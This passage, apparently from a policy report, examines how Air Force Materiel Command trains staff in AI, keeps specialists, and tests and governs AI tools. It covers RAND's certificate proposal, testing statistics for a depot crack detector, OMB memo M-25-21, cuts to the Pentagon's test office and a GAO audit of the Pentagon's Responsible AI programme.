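AFMC has also trained more specialised groups. The Test Pilot School, at Edwards in California, worked with Stanford University and Silicon Valley on a course about AI and other new technologies. AFMC announced the course in February 2025 and called it the school's first major engagement with academia "in recent memory". The course is meant for future leaders of military testing, so a small class could influence how the Air Force tests many aircraft. The Kessel Run course was also small. Its attendance, like the full room at the Tinker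 workshop, is little evidence of what people learned.

The best attendance figure comes from digital engineering, a related subject that uses computer models to design and manage equipment. The Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school at Wright-Patterson, has a certificate program in the subject, and AFMC is one of the sponsors of its courses. Well over 300 airmen and guardians took part over five years, or a little more than 60 a year, according to Dayton Daily News' *Programs target increased digital literacy across Air Force*. At 60 a year, putting 1% of AFMC's workforce through such a program would take almost 15 years, even if every place went to AFMC. Graduate certificates suit a small group of specialists, but AFMC will need something shorter and cheaper for most of its staff.

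### RAND's case for certificates

RAND proposed an intermediate option in August 2026, in a paper described in Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). RAND argued that the Department of the Air Force should treat AI skills as part of readiness in critical career fields, and not only as a matter for technical specialists. Readiness is the military's term for how well prepared a unit is to do its job. If AI skills counted towards it, a commander might have to report a shortage of them like a shortage of mechanics, which would make it easier to ask for money.

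The proposal is mostly for officers and warrant officers, although the researchers think the department could later extend it to enlisted members and civilians. The proposal calls for "just-in-time" training in AI, data literacy and cyber operations, which people would take when their work requires it. It is unclear which career fields the researchers consider critical, but contracting, engineering and supply would be obvious candidates at AFMC.

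RAND prefers "stackable" certificates, which add up to a higher qualification. A contracting officer could earn a first certificate in the basics of data, a second in buying AI and a third in checking a supplier's claims. Each would be useful even if the officer never took the next. Suppose 100 people start the series and a fifth of those remaining drop out before earning each certificate. About 51 would finish, and 29 of the other 49 would leave with at least one certificate. If the same 49 people dropped out of a single long course, none of them would have a qualification.

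The department can build on the digital badges that Air Education and Training Command already describes, which have clear criteria for earning them and, where needed, an expiry date. Expiry dates would be especially useful for AI badges. Someone who learned to use chatbots in 2024 may have learned to work around weaknesses that newer models no longer have, and may know nothing about agents.

RAND suggests considering certificates in promotions and assignments. That would give people a reason to earn them, but also to pick the easiest ones, which would undermine the April plan's shift to proof of skill unless each certificate required completing a realistic task.

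The researchers found a lack of assessments of stackable certificates in military or government organisations, so they recommended pilot programs and studies of the results before any large rollout. They also want the department to check whether continuing technical training fits in with people's main duties. This is a concern at a depot, where engine repairs may have to wait while a mechanic is in class.

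| | RAND's advice | The April plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to train | Officers and warrant officers in critical career fields, perhaps others later | Everyone to a basic level, with higher demands on people in AI jobs |
| How people show their skills | A series of certificates | Proof of skill for those who hold or want an AI job |
| Effect on careers | Certificates could count in promotions and assignments | Experts can advance without becoming managers |
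| Trials | Pilot programs before wider use | None mentioned in the announcement |

The two are mostly compatible. The biggest difference for AFMC is that civilians would have to wait under RAND's proposal, and many of AFMC's engineers, mechanics and contracting staff are civilians. AFMC would do better to start with civilians, since they often stay in the same line of work for many years while officers move on.

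RAND's advice to run trials first is worth following whatever AFMC has put in the November plan. The command could choose 200 contracting specialists and draw lots to decide who takes a course in January and who takes it in June. In May, all 200 would review the same flawed draft contract for an AI tool. If the January group found clearly more of the flaws, AFMC would have good evidence that the course works, and nobody would miss out on it. In *Pathway to AI Readiness*, the Chief Digital and AI Office also tells organisations to ask themselves how they measure the effectiveness of their AI training, which attendance figures alone don't show.

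### Pay and departures

Good training makes people more attractive to other employers. The department acknowledges that it loses AI specialists to industry, but it does not appear to have published how many. It may not know, because it can't count who leaves its AI jobs until it has identified those jobs. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Watch, Read*, an official described a first attempt to find and label data and AI positions in personnel records. The number of labelled positions and people grew significantly, so the department had probably been employing many AI staff without recording them as such.

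The standard federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies can pay experienced engineers several times as much. Even before the April plan, the department's 2025 workforce objectives called for more flexible pay for civilian cyber staff, "beyond existing levels", to make the department competitive. Davenport told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department now plans to "consider special hiring and compensation authorities", such as those for the acquisition workforce. This does not commit the department to raising anyone's pay, and it had not announced the size of any incentives. AFMC employs many acquisition staff, so it should know how well those authorities work.

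The more trained specialists leave, the more AFMC spends for each one it keeps. Suppose it trains 100 AI specialists at $20,000 each, or $2 million in total. If 15% leave every year, 61 remain after three years, and AFMC has spent about $33,000 for each. If 25% leave every year, 42 remain, at about $48,000 each. Losing the additional 19 people probably matters more than the money, because their replacements need time to learn how the depots and program offices work.

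AFMC can't match the salaries of the leading AI companies for more than a few people, but it doesn't need to, because most of its AI work consists of choosing tools, preparing data and adapting existing commercial products. An engineer at Tinker with 15 years of experience, a family in Oklahoma and a future federal pension is less likely to leave for an AI company in San Francisco than a new machine learning graduate. Training such engineers in AI may be the cheapest way for AFMC to get specialists who stay, as long as their supervisors give them time to use what they have learned.

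## Who checks that the AI is safe and works?

Several offices share the job of checking AFMC's AI. A new tool normally needs security approval, some form of testing, legal review and an official who takes responsibility for its use. Federal law and Pentagon and Air Force policy require these checks, so AFMC must carry them out whatever is in its November plan. It is unclear whether the plan adds other checks.

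The table applies the checks to the hypothetical crack detector at Tinker.

| Check | Who does it | Main basis | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | A senior "authorising official", advised by cybersecurity staff | Federal Information Security Management Act | Whether an intruder could alter the photographs or steal them |
| Testing | The office that buys the tool and AFMC's testers; independent testers as well for major weapons | The Air Force department's April strategy; federal law for major weapons | How many cracks the tool misses |
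| Legal review | Lawyers who serve the base or program office | Privacy Act and procurement law; the law of war for weapons | Whether the contract lets the depot train a model on the manufacturer's drawings |
| Human sign-off | The official responsible for the decision | Pentagon AI policy | Who decides that a blade can go back into an engine |

The authorising official grants the authority to operate and so accepts the security risk. The department's chief information security officer sets requirements for AI products, including checks on vendors and their suppliers. The department plans to vet vendors in a "digital proving ground", an isolated environment where a bad product can't damage working networks, according to GovCIO Media & Research.

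A chatbot that looks up internal documents could fetch a secret document for an analyst who isn't cleared to see it if the search does not strictly enforce classification levels. To prevent this, Collins reported, Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions recommended using one searchable index that filters documents by each user's access rights and keeping the model and prompts inside the secure network.

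Lawyers have the most work when AI is part of a weapon. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These rules matter to AFMC because its laboratory runs experiments with uncrewed jets. For office tools, the legal work is more likely to concern personal data. Air Combat Command tells its units to consult their legal office about such data.

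The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, notes that Pentagon strategy leaves decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel. The degree of human control can vary widely in practice, and Air Combat Command allows for a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". These terms usually mean, respectively, that a person approves each action, that a person supervises and can step in, and that the system acts alone. The command also wants a list of AI outputs that people must review because of low accuracy, high risk or poor data. At Tinker, that list might include the results for every blade with a blurry photograph.

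A signature is a weak check if the person signing has no time to review the result. For example, an inspector who must approve 400 results in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each.

### How much testing is enough?

AFMC's Test Center does much of the Air Force's testing during development. For major weapons, a separate organisation, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, then tests whether ordinary crews can use the system in realistic conditions. Federal law generally requires this test before full production. A crack detector or a chatbot is not a major weapon, so the office that buys it probably has a lot of freedom in how to test it.

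The fewer mistakes the engine shop can tolerate, the more evidence it needs. To be 95% sure that its detector misses fewer than 5% of cracked blades, the shop has to test it on about 60 blades with known cracks, and the detector has to find every one. A detector that missed 5% would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). To show that the detector misses fewer than 1%, the shop needs about 300 cracked blades. If mechanics find five a week, collecting 60 takes 12 weeks and collecting 300 takes more than a year.

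Testing on old photographs would be much quicker, as long as they were taken with similar cameras and show similar blades. The shop could also save the photographs and rerun the test whenever the company retrains its model. It should not share them with the company, because a model trained on the test photographs would get a misleadingly high score.

The Department of the Air Force takes a similar view in principle in its April strategy, which calls for continuous testing in proportion to the risk of the mission. But the department also tells testers to work "at the speed of war" and to gather "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". It does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. A month later, Air Combat Command required "rigorously validated" AI and a "comprehensive" testing process throughout the life of each tool. Testers who have to satisfy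 both documents may find it hard to judge when they have tested enough.

### The Data and AI Board's new mandate

The April strategy also shifted the job of the department's Data and AI Board from "a posture of risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". The department wants governance to speed up the use of AI.

Suppose an AFMC program office has to fill in two security forms that require nearly the same information. It reports the problem to the department's Data and AI Center for Excellence, which tries to remove the duplicate. If the center can't, because the forms belong to two different offices, the matter goes to the Data and AI Board and a related body, the Data and AI Group. If they can't resolve it, it goes to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute.

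This would clearly help with duplicate forms, which protect nobody. The harder cases are requirements that slow people down because someone has to look for faults. The strategy has a fast route for an office that wants to drop a test, but no equivalent for a tester who thinks a tool needs another month. Testers can still object, and the board may listen to them. An Air Force spokesperson told GovCIO Media & Research that the center is building a process that balances rapid fielding with "statutory rigor".

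Statutes may not be much help with accuracy, however. The department listed several laws that it will keep obeying:

- the Clinger-Cohen Act, on how agencies plan and buy information technology
- the Privacy Act, on personal records
- the Federal Information Security Management Act
- Section 2222 of Title 10, on the military's business systems
- Section 508, on access for people with disabilities

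It added records management and interoperability standards. None of these mainly concerns how often a crack detector misses a crack. The list is incomplete, and major weapons have their own testing laws. But for an ordinary maintenance tool, the duty to test accuracy seems to rest mostly on policy, so it can be challenged under the April strategy. Good accuracy tests are worth keeping, but someone has to argue for them each time they are challenged.

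### Which White House rules bind the military?

White House memorandum M-25-21, issued by OMB in April 2025, fills part of this gap. It sets rules for high-impact AI and applies to the Pentagon, except for its inventory requirement. But it doesn't cover AI that is a component of a "national security system".

Federal law defines national security systems to include those that are used for intelligence, command forces, form an integral part of a weapon or handle classified information. Systems critical to a military mission also count, unless they are for routine administration and business, which the law says includes logistics, payroll, finance and personnel. On a plain reading, M-25-21 therefore likely covers an unclassified tool that forecasts parts failures, but it does not cover AI that flies a combat jet. Because AFMC does so much logistics, the memorandum may cover more of its AI than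 it does at most other major commands.

If a covered use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the AI before using it, and assess its likely effects
- monitor it afterwards
- train the people who operate it, and keep suitable human oversight
- give people a way to appeal decisions that affect them, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, limited trials can be exempt. The Barrier Removal Board presumably can't waive a White House rule, but the memorandum's own waivers have much the same effect.

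The boundary can lead to different rules for equal risks. If inspectors rely on the crack detector to decide which blades go back into transport aircraft, the tool is probably high-impact and the rules apply. If another depot uses the same software on a classified network for a secret bomber, the rules do not apply, though a missed crack is just as dangerous. AFMC could follow Air Combat Command, which refers its units to M-25-21 for the requirements on high-impact AI without treating national security systems separately.

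### Which costs more, delay or a late fault?

Officials who want fewer checks argue that waiting is dangerous. In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called committee cycles of "months and years" unacceptable, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in the April strategy that adversaries are investing heavily to erode America's advantage. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, which is critical of the rush to adopt AI, quotes Palantir's Shyam Sankar going further. He says the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blames too much regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells software to the military, so it would benefit from faster buying.

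The most direct evidence for approving AI tools quickly comes from combat. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury. His people had turned to available machine learning tools out of necessity. If he is right, a long approval process could have led to the loss of aircraft and perhaps their crews. But he was judging his own command's tool, and his statement does not show which checks, if any, his people skipped.

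Critics reply that faults do more damage when the military finds them late. An error found in a trial may set work back a few days, while the same error in 500 aircraft may ground them. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic named Dalton, who called Hegseth's 90-day deadline for benchmarks "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". Dalton also asked who would be responsible if somebody misused AI trained on intelligence data: the office that produced the data, the office that ordered its release, or the contractor. The critics' evidence consists mostly of warnings and weakened safeguards. Neither side has published a comparison of the harm from delay and from late faults in military AI.

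To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a new tool would save $100,000 a month. Three months of testing would then cost $300,000 in lost savings. Suppose also that the tool has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, and that testing would find four out of five such faults.

| Cost of a serious fault in use | Expected loss that testing avoids | Gain or loss from testing |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 (a chatbot makes errors in reports) | $40,000 | –$260,000 |
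| $5 million (a supply tool orders the wrong parts) | $400,000 | +$100,000 |
| $50 million (a missed crack destroys an engine and damages the aircraft) | $4 million | +$3.7 million |

Hegseth's argument is strong for the chatbot but weak for the crack detector. In a war, each month of delay could do far more harm, which would favour speed for more tools. A single rule for all AI will be badly wrong for some of these cases. AFMC has nearly all of them, so it would gain more than most commands from sorting its tools by how much harm a fault could do.

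### Where the Pentagon's independent test office stands

Much of the critics' concern is about the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that has overseen weapons testing for more than 40 years. It is independent of the services whose weapons it assesses. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

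The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, or about six per civilian post after the cuts, compared with 1.4 before. Some of those posts are administrative. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they did not know. The end of one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

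The office's staff are particularly worried about the "middle tier of acquisition," a route for buying weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps. They fear that the services could use it to avoid tests that the law requires. In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million to oversee more programs that use this route, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list.

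As of June 2026 the office was analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress, and GAO reported no decision to restore the posts. AFMC manages many of the Air Force's weapon programs, so the cuts may reduce outside scrutiny of the AI in new aircraft and missiles. They matter much less for AFMC's chatbots and depot software, which a weapons-testing office would not normally examine.

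### The audit of October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on five ethical principles from 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets on matters such as governance, testing and trust, and a 2022 plan divided these into 64 lines of work. Pentagon headquarters provides the guidance, and the military services have to carry it out with their own people and money.

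The headquarters side is thinly staffed. The Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) noted that one of the 10 was for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. By then the Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases, or 126 for each person in the division, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

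The council in which the services share their experience with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Without the meetings, Air Force officials who were setting up their own system of AI governance had difficulty learning what other parts of the military were doing. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting how often it must meet, so GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

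GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the military, including the Air Force, about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Six had identified risks in operational use. The four that had not may be the bigger concern, since almost any useful tool carries some risk, although some projects were at an early stage.

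The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, and GAO cautioned that its 10 projects can't represent the whole department. It did not report on AFMC separately. In one answer, the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A tester who doesn't know what a company trained its model on can't tell whether the training data included the test photographs. AFMC's program offices and contracting staff could require companies to disclose this in new contracts. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

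The October audit recommends that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office give the council a charter that sets out roles, responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the office deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

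GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older AI recommendations, which were still open in May 2026. Some of these recommendations concern the workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce. An order from Congress would have more authority than the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal department instruction.

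### Do airmen trust the tools?

The Pentagon's 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. If that is correct, leaving seven of 10 posts empty could slow the adoption that Hegseth wants.

There is little direct evidence on whether airmen trust AI. According to the headline of Tucker's September article, the Air Force's future plans depend on that trust. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that adoption across the Pentagon was still below 50% in June despite that increase. Use is a poor measure of trust, because people may use a chatbot every day but check every sentence, or trust it but have no work for it. PANDA's low use in 2023 could likewise reflect distrust or heavy workloads.

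Experiments could provide better evidence. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center has described a two-week experiment called MASH on how people and machines make decisions together. Such experiments are most useful if they measure whether people trust the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. At Tinker, more trust would be harmful if inspectors stopped looking closely at blades that the detector had passed. The shop could test this by occasionally giving inspectors a blade with a known crack, marked as sound, and counting how many catch it before it leaves the bench.
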